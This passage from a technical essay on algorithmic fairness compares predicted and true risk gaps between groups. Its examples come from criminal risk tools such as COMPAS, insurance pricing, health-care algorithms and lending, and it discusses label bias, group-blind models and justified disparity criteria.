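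Moving the cut-off sometimes corrects the problem. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), the source of the measure used in the 2026 study, re-examined a model that labelled people in photographs as men or women. The model labelled 75.6% as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Choosing a cut-off that matched the true share reduced an older measure of amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Wang and Russakovsky therefore warn against using a cut-off of 0.5 by default.

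Matching the overall share can still leave the gap between the groups wrong. If the groups in the opening case are the same size, half of the defendants reoffend and the court gives half of them a high rating. To match the shares within each group too, the court would have to pick 51% of A at random for a high rating, because everyone in A has the same score.

### How large a gap can risk justify?

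Menghani and colleagues propose a limit on the gap in false positive rates that depends on the difference in risk:

FPR_A − FPR_B ≤ λ × (p_A − p_B).

The parameter λ limits how large a gap in false positive rates a difference in risk can justify. If λ is 2 and group A's risk is 10 points higher than group B's, A's false positive rate may be up to 20 points higher. If A's risk is no higher than B's, A's false positive rate must be no higher either. A violation is called "insufficiently justified disparate impact". A matching criterion covers true positives.

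The quantity p is the average true risk among people who did not have the outcome, since only they can be false positives. It equals the base rate when everyone in a group has the same risk, but differs from it when risks vary. If half of a group has a 10% risk and half has a 60% risk, the base rate is 35%, but p is about 25%. In the opening case, the false positive rates are 100% and 0%, so the criterion holds only if λ is at least 100 ÷ 2 = 50.

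The formula for λ comes from a comparison of costs. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Rating a person with true risk p high instead of low avoids a false negative with probability p and causes a false positive with probability 1 − p. The expected benefit is

p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP = p × (c_FP + c_FN) − c_FP,

which rises with p at the rate c_FP + c_FN. Menghani and colleagues assume that a disparity in false positive rates has a cost of its own, c_D, in proportion to its size. They require this cost to be no larger than the extra benefit that comes from A's higher risk:

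c_D × (FPR_A − FPR_B) ≤ (c_FP + c_FN) × (p_A − p_B).

Dividing by c_D gives λ = (c_FP + c_FN) / c_D. The more a society minds the disparity, the smaller λ is. One weakness of the derivation is that the right-hand side depends only on average risks, so it doesn't measure how much good a particular cut-off does.

If λ is zero, no difference in risk can justify unequal false positive rates. Applying the same rule to true positive rates as well gives equalised odds for ratings. If λ is very large, almost any disparity is acceptable as long as A's risk is even slightly higher.

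Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) take an approach close to that extreme in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. They estimate each person's risk from all the available data, then check whether people with similar risk get similar treatment. In data on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, they found that officers searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. Their method detects such double standards, but the court with the 50% cut-off has none, so it would pass. Menghani and colleagues think a 2-point difference in risk is too small to justify such different treatment, though they would accept the same decisions if the risks were 99% and 1%.

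### What the experiments found

To test the criterion, Menghani and colleagues built an algorithm that searches for the subgroup with the most significant violation. In one experiment, they estimated realistic risks of reoffending from the COMPAS data, then inflated the scores of a randomly chosen subgroup. When the inflation was slight, the search was most likely to find that subgroup at intermediate values of λ. At λ = 0 it tended to pick out groups with high base rates instead, and at large values it found little or nothing. This supports using intermediate values to detect biased scores, but it can't establish how much disparity is morally acceptable.

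They also examined the real COMPAS ratings, with a cut-off at a 45% chance of rearrest. The false positive rate was 44.8% for black defendants and 22.0% for everyone else, which violated the criterion for values of λ below 3. At 3 and above, the search found no subgroup with a significant violation. With λ at 1, after the algorithm corrected the worst case, it found a less obvious group, women under 25 charged with felonies.

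Separate cut-offs of 50% for black defendants and 40% for everyone else brought the false positive rates to 34.3% and 32.5%. Part of that improvement came from mistakenly rating more non-black defendants as high risk.

Another option is to draw each person's cut-off at random. If the court in the opening case drew cut-offs evenly between 40% and 60%, then 55% of A and 45% of B would get a high rating, and the criterion would hold for any λ of 5 or more. Drawing them evenly between 0% and 100% would make the decision gap equal the true gap, because each person's chance of a high rating would equal their score. The drawback is that two people with the same risk could get different ratings by luck. Menghani and colleagues consider adding such luck deliberately undesirable, but note that defendants already face it when a court assigns them to a harsh or a lenient judge.

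### Choosing λ is a value judgement

Whether a disparity counts as justified depends on a number, λ, that somebody has to choose. Menghani and colleagues suggest calculating it from a policy-maker's answer to a question. Suppose one system has false positive rates of 40% and 20% in two groups of equal size, and another has the same rate in both. How high would that shared rate have to be before the policy-maker preferred the unequal system? A policy-maker who answers 35% would accept a 5-point rise in the average rate to remove a 20-point disparity. If false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, that gives λ = 2, and an answer of 32% gives λ = 5.

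The COMPAS ratings are unfair under the first answer but acceptable under the second, although the two answers to the hypothetical question differ by only three percentage points. Few people could defend their answer that precisely.

Menghani and colleagues call this dependence on λ perhaps the criterion's most important limitation, and they ask whether the person choosing λ adequately represents the people affected. They suggest consulting many groups, especially those who would otherwise have no say. Alternatively, an auditor can report results for a wide range of λ values and let readers apply their own. They accept that this may not settle a policy, but argue that such decisions need more than a fairness test anyway. A fixed rule still involves a judgement about λ, because requiring equal error rates amounts to choosing λ = 0.

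## How the model is built

An insurer that includes group membership in a simple regression will often get the predicted gap exactly right without trying. Suppose the regression predicts a year's claims from an intercept, a term for mileage, and a term that equals 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. In many common regressions, the best fit satisfies

Σ (hᵢ − yᵢ) × xᵢ = 0 for every term x in the model,

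where hᵢ is customer i's score, yᵢ is that customer's actual claims, and the sum runs over everyone in the training data.

1. The intercept equals 1 for everyone, so the errors of all customers add up to zero.
2. The group term equals 1 only for members of A, so their errors add up to zero.
3. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves the errors of B's members, which therefore also add up to zero.

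On the training data, the mean error is zero in each group, so the predicted gap equals the gap in recorded claims. This is true even if the model's estimate of the effect of mileage is badly wrong. For new customers, the two gaps are only approximately equal.

According to Charpentier, Denuit and Trufin (2021), in *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning*, North American actuaries in the 1960s set premiums so that total premiums matched total claims at each level of every important risk factor, such as age or gender. In the late 1980s, a large family of regressions was found to do this automatically, which helped those regressions spread through the profession.

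### When the equations fail

The equations above hold only for some combinations of the assumed outcome distribution and the link function, which converts the weighted sum of a model's terms into a prediction. Each standard distribution has one "canonical" link that produces these equations. For any other link, *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) gives a general version in which each error has an extra weight that depends on the prediction.

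Suppose an insurer models claim sizes with a gamma distribution and a logarithmic link, which is not canonical for that distribution. The extra weight is then 1 divided by the prediction, so percentage errors cancel out rather than dollar errors. The next table shows an invented example with the same number of customers in each of the four combinations of group and mileage.

| | Low mileage: predicted (actual) | High mileage: predicted (actual) | Average predicted | Average actual |
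|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $400 ($480) | $800 ($640) | $600 | $560 |
| Group B | $200 ($160) | $400 ($480) | $300 | $320 |

Actual claims are 20% above the prediction in two of the four combinations of group and mileage, and 20% below it in the other two. These percentages cancel within each group and at each mileage, so these predictions are the gamma model's best fit. The model includes a group term, but the predicted gap between the groups is $300 and the true gap is $240.

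Wüthrich compares three ways to make total predictions match total claims again. In this example, they affect the gap differently.

- The insurer can shift the intercept after fitting. With a logarithmic link, this multiplies every prediction by the same factor, here 440/450, and the predicted gap is still $293.
- It can refit the model under the condition that the totals match. This fixes the overall average but not necessarily the average in each group.
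- It can refit the model as if the outcomes followed a distribution for which the link is canonical. This brings back the equation for every term, including the group term, so the predicted gap is $240.

Wüthrich proves that the second method is the most accurate of the three in large samples, if the insurer has made the right assumption about how much claims vary. An insurer that also wants the correct gap could use that method with a separate condition for each group.

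Newer methods have no such guarantee. Charpentier and colleagues report that neural networks and boosting, which combines many small decision trees, generally underestimate total claims significantly, even on the training data. To correct this, the researchers replace each premium with the average claims of customers who have similar premiums. This produces global calibration, but the predicted gap between two groups can still be too wide.

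### Accuracy limits the error in the gap

An algorithm that predicts nearly as well as possible must also get the gap nearly right. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, compare an algorithm's prediction loss with that of the best possible score, which uses both a person's features and their group. The difference is the excess loss. If the loss is the squared error and a group makes up a share p of the population, they prove that

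the group's calibration error ≤ 2 × √(excess loss / p).

This also limits the group's mean error and therefore the error in the predicted gap. A direct argument gives a tighter limit for squared error.

1. The excess loss is the average squared difference between the algorithm's score and the best possible score.
2. Within a group, the best possible score averages to the base rate, so the average difference is the group's mean error. The average of the squared differences is at least the square of that.
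3. If A makes up a share p of the population, then p × e_A² + (1 − p) × e_B² ≤ excess loss.

It follows that the predicted gap can differ from the true gap by at most

√(excess loss / [p(1 − p)]).

With an excess loss of 0.0001, the predicted risk gap can differ from the true gap by at most 2 percentage points if the groups are the same size, and by at most 4.6 points if A makes up 5% of the population.

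The theorem applies even to an algorithm that is never given anyone's group, but the limit may then be too loose to be useful. Liu and colleagues attribute the excess loss to three sources: imperfect training, a model too simple to capture the pattern, and features that don't contain the relevant information about the group. More training data reduces only the loss from the first source.

The researchers tested this with census data on 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Departures from predictive equity shrank as the training data grew, and increased when the researchers removed features or restricted the model's coefficients more tightly. Leaving out sex and race made the scores' calibration only slightly worse, probably because the other features carried much of the same information. This is encouraging for models with many features,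 but we can't assume the same for a model with only a few.

### Leaving out the group

Many models are group-blind because the law forbids using the group, as it does for sex in insurance in the European Union. Suppose each member of A has expected claims of $100, each member of B has expected claims of $60, the groups are the same size, and the insurer can't tell which group a person is in. It charges everyone the average, $80. The gap inequality holds, as it does for any uniform price, but each member of B overpays by $20.

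If the insurer has other information, a perfectly trained group-blind model predicts each person's risk as the average risk of everyone with the same features, whichever group they are in. This can make the predicted gap too small, too large or reversed. In the next example, two groups of equal size differ in how often their members have a warning sign.

| | With the sign | Without the sign | Base rate | Average group-blind score |
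|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% of members, with a risk of 40% | 40% of members, with a risk of 10% | 28% | 35% |
| Group B | 20% of members, with a risk of 70% | 80% of members, with a risk of 20% | 30% | 23% |
| Group-blind score | 47.5% | 16.7% | | |

Group B has a slightly higher base rate here, but group A's average score is 12 percentage points higher than B's. The model assigns a high risk to the sign partly because the sign is so serious in B, but it applies that risk mostly to members of A, who have the sign three times as often as members of B.

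Only the absolute gap inequality fails here. The signed inequality does not detect the problem, because B's average score minus A's is −12 points, which is less than the true gap of 2.

A small change makes the signed version fail too. If the risks in A were 50% with the sign and 20% without it, A's base rate would be 38% and B's would still be 30%. The average scores would be 41% and 27%, so the predicted gap would be 14 points and the true gap 8.

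A perfectly trained group-blind model is globally calibrated. By the earlier rule for globally calibrated scores, it exaggerates the risk gap between the groups only if members of the higher-risk group are, on balance, safer than members of the other group with the same score.

An understated risk gap can harm patients. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from age and body mass index for 18,000 adults in an American health survey. Without race and ethnicity, the model underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5%. The model gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, when the observed rate at that score was close to 2%. It gave a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5 a risk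 of 1.9%, when the actual rate was 1.3%.

Under the model without race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening that was likely to benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would have had one whose expected drawbacks outweighed its expected benefits. The model that included race and ethnicity did not make these systematic errors. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to leave race out of medical predictions, such as guarding against biological determinism, but stress that doing so leaves patients in every group worse off.

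The group-blind model narrows the predicted risk gap between Asian and white patients, so it satisfies the gap inequality. But a high score leads these patients to a useful test, so the narrower gap hurts the higher-risk group. The inequality protects that group only where a high score is a burden, as it is for a borrower or a defendant.

### Weak predictors

A model can predict the gap correctly even with weak predictors. In *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, Reich (2021) considers a lender whose financial data fully explain the average difference between two groups, so that applicants with the same data have the same average ability to repay in either group. Reich proves that the best group-blind scores are then calibrated within both groups, which makes the predicted gap correct however little the data reveal about individuals.

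Uncertainty still puts strong applicants from the weaker group at a disadvantage, because it pulls scores towards the group's average. In Reich's model, which assumes normal distributions, the expected score of someone with a given ability is

(1 − γ) × the group's average ability + γ × the person's own ability,

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the scores capture. Suppose the groups' average abilities are 40 and 60 and γ is 0.5. Someone with an ability of 70 can expect a score of 55 in the first group and 65 in the second, although the average scores are exactly right.

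Reich suggests collecting more data about the group with the lower average. If the extra data raised that group's γ to 0.8, the expected score of a member with an ability of 70 would rise from 55 to 64. The group's average score would stay at 40, so this would help able applicants without changing the predicted gap.

If the data don't explain the difference between the groups, weak predictors pull scores towards the average of the whole population, and the predicted gap shrinks. In the extreme case, everyone pays $80 and the predicted gap is zero.

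### Regularisation

Regularisation penalises large coefficients to stop a model from treating noise as a pattern. It can weaken a group term that would otherwise make the gap correct. Take the groups with expected claims of $100 and $60 again, and let the model predict 80 + d for A and 80 − d for B. The best fit without a penalty has d = 20. If the model minimises the total squared error plus a penalty of λ × d² on N customers, the best value is

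d = 20 × N / (N + λ).

With 100 customers and λ = 25, d is 16. The predictions are $96 and $64, so the predicted gap is $32 instead of $40. With 10,000 customers and the same penalty, the predicted gap is $39.90, so the distortion is largest when data are scarce.

A penalty on the group term can also widen the predicted gap. In the second warning-sign example, a group-blind model predicted a gap of 14 points when the true gap was 8. A regression with an unpenalised group term would correct this, but penalising that term would push the predicted gap back towards 14.

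### When the population changes

A model that predicted the gap correctly at training may be wrong about later customers. Suppose half of group A's members have expected claims of $150 and half $50, and the insurer charges everyone in A the average, $100. Everyone in group B has expected claims of $60 and pays $60. If the insurer then attracts safer drivers, so that only a quarter of A's members have expected claims of $150, A's average falls to $75. The true gap is now $15, but the predicted gap is still $40.

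If the model had distinguished the two kinds of driver in A, its average prediction for A would automatically have fallen to $75 too. But more detailed predictions help only if the risk of each kind of driver stays the same. If driving itself becomes safer or more dangerous for one group, the insurer needs new data.

Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, separate these two kinds of change by holding each customer type's risk fixed while varying the mix of types. They note that an insurer may care about its present customers, while a regulator cares about everyone who might buy a policy. The same prices can have different average effects on a protected group in these two populations, so anyone testing the gap has to specify which population they are using.

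### The discrimination-free premium

A group-blind model can still use other features as stand-ins for the group. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with invented health insurance data in which women claim more often than men and are more likely to smoke.

| Claims per 100 customers | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 24.1 | 21.4 |
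| Men | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Group-blind price | 22.9 | 17.6 |
| Discrimination-free price | 20.0 | 18.4 |

The group-blind price for smokers is close to the women's rate because 85% of the smokers are women. Smokers therefore pay partly for smoking and partly for probably being female. To remove the second part, Lindholm and colleagues average the women's and men's rates with the same weights for everyone:

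price for features x = Σ (risk of someone with features x in group d) × (weight of group d).

If the weights are the groups' shares of all customers, here 45% women and 55% men, the price for smokers falls to 20.0. Smokers then pay more than non-smokers only because smoking is associated with more claims among people of the same sex.

The calculation needs data on customers' sex, even though the final price does not depend on it. The resulting premiums fall slightly short, covering 110.77 of 112 claims. To restore the total, Lindholm and colleagues propose raising every price by the same amount or percentage, or changing the weights to 48.3% women. These corrections do not restore the gap between the groups.

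The next table compares the average prices. Its last row applies the same formula to the first warning-sign example.

| Groups compared | True averages (gap) | Group-blind (gap) | Discrimination-free (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, claims per 100 | 22.7 and 16.0 (6.7) | 20.3 and 18.0 (2.3) | 19.2 and 18.5 (0.7) |
| A and B, warning sign | 28% and 30% (−2 points) | 35% and 23% (12 points) | 39% and 23% (16 points) |

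In the insurance example, the discrimination-free price satisfies the gap inequality but removes nearly all of the true gap, so men subsidise women. In the warning-sign example, it widens the reversed gap. The group-blind score for people with the sign was 47.5%, lowered by the many members of A who have the sign but are at lower risk. Weighting the two groups equally raises the score to 55%, and most people who receive it are in A.

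So removing stand-ins for the group does not guarantee an accurate gap. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) similarly prove in *What is fair?* that a price can avoid using stand-ins and still fail three standard tests of group fairness, including equalised odds. Their definition of avoiding stand-ins concerns how an insurer calculates a price, which must stay the same for given features if only the association between those features and the protected groups changes. The gap inequality instead concerns the average result.

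### Matching the gap without using the group

An insurer could also match the gap exactly without using customers' sex. In the smoking example, it would have to charge smokers for 30.5 claims per 100 customers and non-smokers for 14.8. Women would then pay for 22.7 claims on average and men for 16.0, which are their true averages. But a male smoker would pay for nearly twice his true risk of 16.7, because smoking would serve as a substitute for sex much more than it does in the ordinary group-blind price.

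Compared with the group-blind prices, smokers pay 7.6 more, which funds a discount of 2.8 for non-smokers. Hansen and colleagues study such transfers between classes of customers. They calculate which average effects on protected groups an insurer can achieve and how far individual prices must move from individual risks to achieve them. That distance depends on how the groups are spread across the classes. If women and men were almost equally likely to smoke, the transfers would have to be far larger, and if they were equally likely, no transfer could change the gap.

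The transfers also balance only for the population used to design them. About 27% of the customers in the example smoke. If only 10% of next year's customers smoked, the discounts would exceed the surcharges by about 1.7 claims per 100 customers.

### Multicalibrated premiums

If an insurer is allowed to use group membership in pricing, it can correct the premiums directly. Denuit and colleagues give two methods for making premiums multicalibrated. The first replaces each premium with the average claims of people in the same group with the same premium. The second sorts customers into premium bands, measures the average error for each group in each band, and adjusts the premiums by part of that error. It repeats these steps until the remaining adjustments are small.

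Some groups have few customers in a band, so the second method combines a group's own error with the error of the whole band. The weight on the group's own error is w/(w + c), where w is the number of policy-years in the group and c is a number the actuary chooses. Suppose premiums are $40 too low for a group and $10 too low for its band as a whole, and c is 100. With 50 policy-years, the weight is one third and the estimated error is $20. With 900 policy-years, the weight is 90% and the estimate is $37.

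Denuit and colleagues tested the methods on 677,991 French motor insurance policies, predicting how often customers would claim. They grouped the policies by the age of the car: up to 3 years, over 3 and up to 9, and over 9. They trained a regression on 60% of the policies and kept 20% for the final test. The original premiums were clearly too low in the highest bands. Correcting each band as a whole removed that pattern but left errors that differed by the age of the car. Correcting each group separately within each band brought these errors close to zero.

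| Premiums | Deviance (lower is better) | Gini coefficient (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36,311 | 0.578 |
| Corrected by band | 33,883 | 0.724 |
| Corrected by band and group | 33,780 | 0.688 |

The deviance measures how badly the premiums fit the claims, and the Gini coefficient measures how well they separate higher from lower risks. Denuit and colleagues conclude that multicalibration improves premiums, whereas fairness requirements usually make predictions worse. Most of the improvement in fit came from correcting by band, which reduced the deviance by 6.7%. Adding the groups reduced it by another 0.3% but lowered the Gini coefficient.

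The experiment is also an easy test of the predicted gap between groups. Car age is not a protected trait, and the original regression used it, so the average premium for each age group was probably close to right from the start. The method mainly corrected errors at particular premium levels, which can cancel out in a group's average.

Neither method works if the law forbids using group membership. Denuit and colleagues prove that the first correction then generally produces a premium the insurer may not charge, except when people with the same premium already have the same average claims in every group. For the insurer that charges everyone $80, the correction would bring back separate prices of $100 and $60.

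## When recorded outcomes misstate true risk

Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups commit a new offence within two years. Police record 60% of the offenders in group A but only 40% of those in group B, perhaps because they patrol A's neighbourhoods more heavily. The recorded rates are then 18% in A and 12% in B. A score calibrated to these records in each group has the same two averages, so its predicted gap matches the recorded gap of 6 percentage points. The gap inequality and base rate tracking both appear to hold, but the true gap is zero, so the score overstates it by 6 points.

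The inequality concerns true risk, but anyone who tests it has to use records. Let u be the share of a whole group whose outcome is missing from the records, which is 12% in A and 18% in B. The recorded rate is then μ − u, and

e_A − e_B = (the same difference measured from the records) − (u_A − u_B).

In the example, this is 0 − (12 − 18) = 6 points. More data of the same kind would not reduce the error. If the records also contain false entries, such as arrests of innocent people, u is the share of missed outcomes minus the share of false entries.

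A test that uses recorded outcomes is too lenient if the records miss a smaller share of offenders in the higher-risk group than in the other group, and too strict if they miss a larger share. It can be too strict even when the police are equally thorough in both groups. Suppose the true offending rates are 40% in group A and 20% in group B, and police record half of the offenders in each. The recorded rates are then 20% and 10%. An algorithm that predicted offending perfectly would have a predicted gap of 20 points, twice the recorded gap, and would fail the test. The ratio version of the inequality avoids this mistake because A's rate is twice B's in both the records and reality.

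### Arrests as a measure of crime

ProPublica and Northpointe both judged COMPAS by new arrests. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) explains that most American risk tools predict arrests because nobody has a full record of who committed past crimes. According to FBI figures for 2017, police made arrests for only 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences. A higher arrest rate in one group may reflect more crime, more enforcement or both. A learning algorithm cannot remove any part of the difference that is due to enforcement, and at best reproduces the patterns in its data (Morgenstern and Roth, 2021, *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*).

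For drug offences, the distortion is probably the same as in the opening example. Mayson reports that black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but that police have arrested black people for it far more often. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), many risk tools still count drug arrests as new crimes.

Some researchers therefore prefer to test tools on arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) checked this using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim.

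| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

On these figures, arrests for robbery and assault understate the risk of black offenders relative to white offenders. Most of the difference in arrest rates comes from where the offences took place. In Tennessee, police made arrests for 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville, with little difference between black and white offenders in either place. But Memphis had 51% of the state's incidents with black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence against black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but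 they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

Risk tools also cannot use these arrest rates directly. The rates leave out crimes that the police never heard about, and they apply to single offences, whereas a tool predicts whether a person will be arrested at least once. If someone commits three offences and the chances of arrest are independent, the overall rates of 42% and 56% become about 80% and 91%, and the difference falls from 14 points to 11.

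### How much hidden crime would change the verdict?

Even when nobody knows how many offences the records miss, an analyst can calculate how many missed offences would overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). For simplicity, they assumed that arrests captured all reoffending by black defendants but missed some by white defendants. If 4% of the white defendants had reoffended without an arrest, COMPAS could fail a standard test of predictive equity, depending on which defendants they were. At 7%, it could fail whoever they were. In a stricter test that compared the groups at each score, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make COMPAS fail if all of them had a score of 8.

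The researchers also used Pennsylvania sentencing data to build a tool that seemed to overstate white offenders' risk. Unrecorded reoffending by about 3% of the white offenders could fully explain this. If the share were much higher, the tool would be understating their risk.

The predicted gap is simpler to analyse because it doesn't matter which defendants reoffended without an arrest. In Broward County, the rearrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a gap of 12 points. If another 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the true gap would be 8 points, and a score that matched the rearrest rates would exaggerate it by 4 points. At 12%, the true gap would disappear. Fogliato and colleagues found that even then, the disparities in error rates would in most cases be larger than those ProPublica reported.

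### Correcting for unequal recording

If an analyst knew the recording rates in the opening example from surveys, they could divide 18% by 0.6 and 12% by 0.4 to recover the true rate of 30% in both groups. In practice, recording rates vary by offence and city, and few are known. Mayson warns that adjusting the data without knowing the real rates only replaces one distortion with another. She recommends predicting an outcome that is recorded fairly, such as a specific serious crime, and making no prediction if no such outcome exists.

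Another remedy is to give the algorithm less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so this person has probably committed fewer of them. But the same policing makes another arrest more likely. Adding the neighbourhood to the model can therefore improve its predictions of arrest while making its predictions of crime worse.

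They prove that leaving out such a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among otherwise similar people, the feature raises predicted arrests but is associated with less crime, or the reverse. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the prediction depends linearly on the feature. The feature's relationship with crime can't be observed, so when the researchers applied the idea to 25,918 felony cases from an American county, they had to simulate the offending.

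Another approach combines recorded outcomes with the judgements of the people who handle the cases, such as staff who screen child abuse reports. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) describes this as a way to get closer to the true outcome. The approach helps only if those judgements don't share the bias in the records.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

A record can be accurate but measure the wrong thing. American health systems use algorithms to find patients with complex needs, who then receive extra help from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

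| Average | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score (percentile) | 52 | 50 |
| Yearly cost | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.90 | 1.20 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. At the same level of illness, less money went to their care, partly because they had less access to it. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits than white patients.

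Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, this raised the share of selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

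The algorithm understated the gap in illness, so it satisfied the gap inequality in its ratio form. As in the diabetes example, this harmed the higher-risk group because people with high scores received help. An insurer could have used the same predictions to set aside money for next year's claims without this error, because cost would have been the right outcome to predict. Anyone comparing a predicted gap with a true one first has to decide which risk the score is supposed to measure.

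The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic illness. The new target reduced bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. The measure of bias was the number of extra chronic illnesses among black patients compared with white patients at the same score, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

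A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, used a sample of 1,024 patients to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses as possible targets. It concluded that even a small sample could identify the least biased target.

Chronic illness is also an imperfect target. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that recorded diagnoses depend on doctors' judgement and patients' circumstances. People who see doctors less have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the true gap in illness may have been larger than the recorded one. As a partial check, blood tests showed that average blood sugar (HbA1c) was 6.4% for Black patients and 5.9% for white patients.

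### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it lends to 50% of the applicants in group A and 80% of those in group B, and 10% of the borrowers in each group default. The bank's algorithm scores these borrowers correctly. It predicts that 40% of the refused applicants in A and 30% of those in B would have defaulted. The average predicted risk over all applicants is therefore 25% in A and 14% in B, a gap of 11 points.

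If the predictions for refused applicants are right, the true gap is also 11 points. But if the bank has been too harsh on group A, and only 20% of its refused applicants would have defaulted, A's base rate is 15% and the true gap is 1 point. The bank's records would be the same in both cases. Without any assumption about the refused applicants, A's base rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55% and B's from 8% to 28%, so the true gap could be anywhere from −23 to +47 points.

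If a bank tends to refuse riskier applicants, data on borrowers alone will make the group it screens more strictly look safer than it is. Data on released defendants have the same problem when courts detain the defendants they consider most dangerous. Counting detained defendants as people who did not reoffend makes their group look even safer.

The most direct correction is to lend to a random sample of the applicants whom the bank would normally refuse. Courts cannot easily release dangerous defendants at random, but they can learn from differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. Strict judges release 50% of defendants, of whom 20% reoffend, and lenient judges release 80%, of whom 26% reoffend. If the lenient judges release everyone whom the strict ones would, the additional 30% of defendants reoffend at a rate of (0.8 × 26% − 0.5 × 20%) / 0.3 = 36%. The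 risk of the remaining 20%, whom no judge releases, is still unknown.

A larger sample can help when a tool is applied to people unlike those used to build it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of an Ohio tool that developers built from 452 local defendants and courts now use across the country. The Public Safety Assessment, by contrast, drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. However, even a very large sample of released defendants cannot show what detained defendants would have done if released.

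### Why nobody can test one person's risk

Even complete and accurate records would not contain anyone's true risk. Baumann and Loi argue that actuarial fairness is therefore impossible to test directly, for individuals or for groups. An insurer cannot repeat Ruth's year many times to average out her luck. It can average the claims of similar people instead, but the result depends on which people count as similar, which is the reference class problem again. Actuarial group fairness has the same problem because it compares people of equal true risk.

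Narrower classes describe a person better but are harder to measure. As Morgenstern and Roth point out, when a model uses many features, the data contain few or no people with any exact combination of them.

Baumann and Loi's formula for actuarial group fairness is also stricter than Dolman and Semenovich's original definition. It adds that the average premium at each level of risk must equal the average expected claims of everyone insured. Read literally, this would require people like Ruth and people like Martin to pay the same on average, which is close to community rating. The argument about testing doesn't depend on this added requirement.

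### Using the best estimate instead

Dolman and Semenovich propose replacing true risk with a best estimate, but this makes the test circular if the estimate comes from the insurer's own pricing model. They add that the estimate itself must be fair, but don't say how to make it fair. A circular test would miss the error in the opening example. A court that relied on the arrest-based scores of 18% and 12% would pass because it would treat people with the same score alike, even though everyone's true risk might be 30%.

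The test is informative when the estimate comes from a different source, but its result then depends on which source is used. In the next example, an insurer sets premiums by mileage, while an auditor also knows who drives at night.

| Customers | Expected claims | Premium | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage, daytime | $200 | $400 | 25% | 25% |
| Low mileage, night | $600 | $400 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
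| High mileage, daytime | $600 | $800 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| High mileage, night | $1,000 | $800 | 25% | 25% |

If the groups are the same size, each premium equals the average expected claims at that mileage. Customers with equal risk by the insurer's estimate pay the same in both groups, but customers with equal risk by the auditor's estimate do not. For example, among customers with expected claims of $600 by the auditor's estimate, those in A pay an average of $700 and those in B pay $500. A second auditor with data on braking might reach a third result.

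Baumann and Loi conclude that choosing the classes requires a moral judgement that the insurer cannot derive from its statistics. The philosopher Lily Hu has raised the same problem as an objection to fairness criteria more generally.

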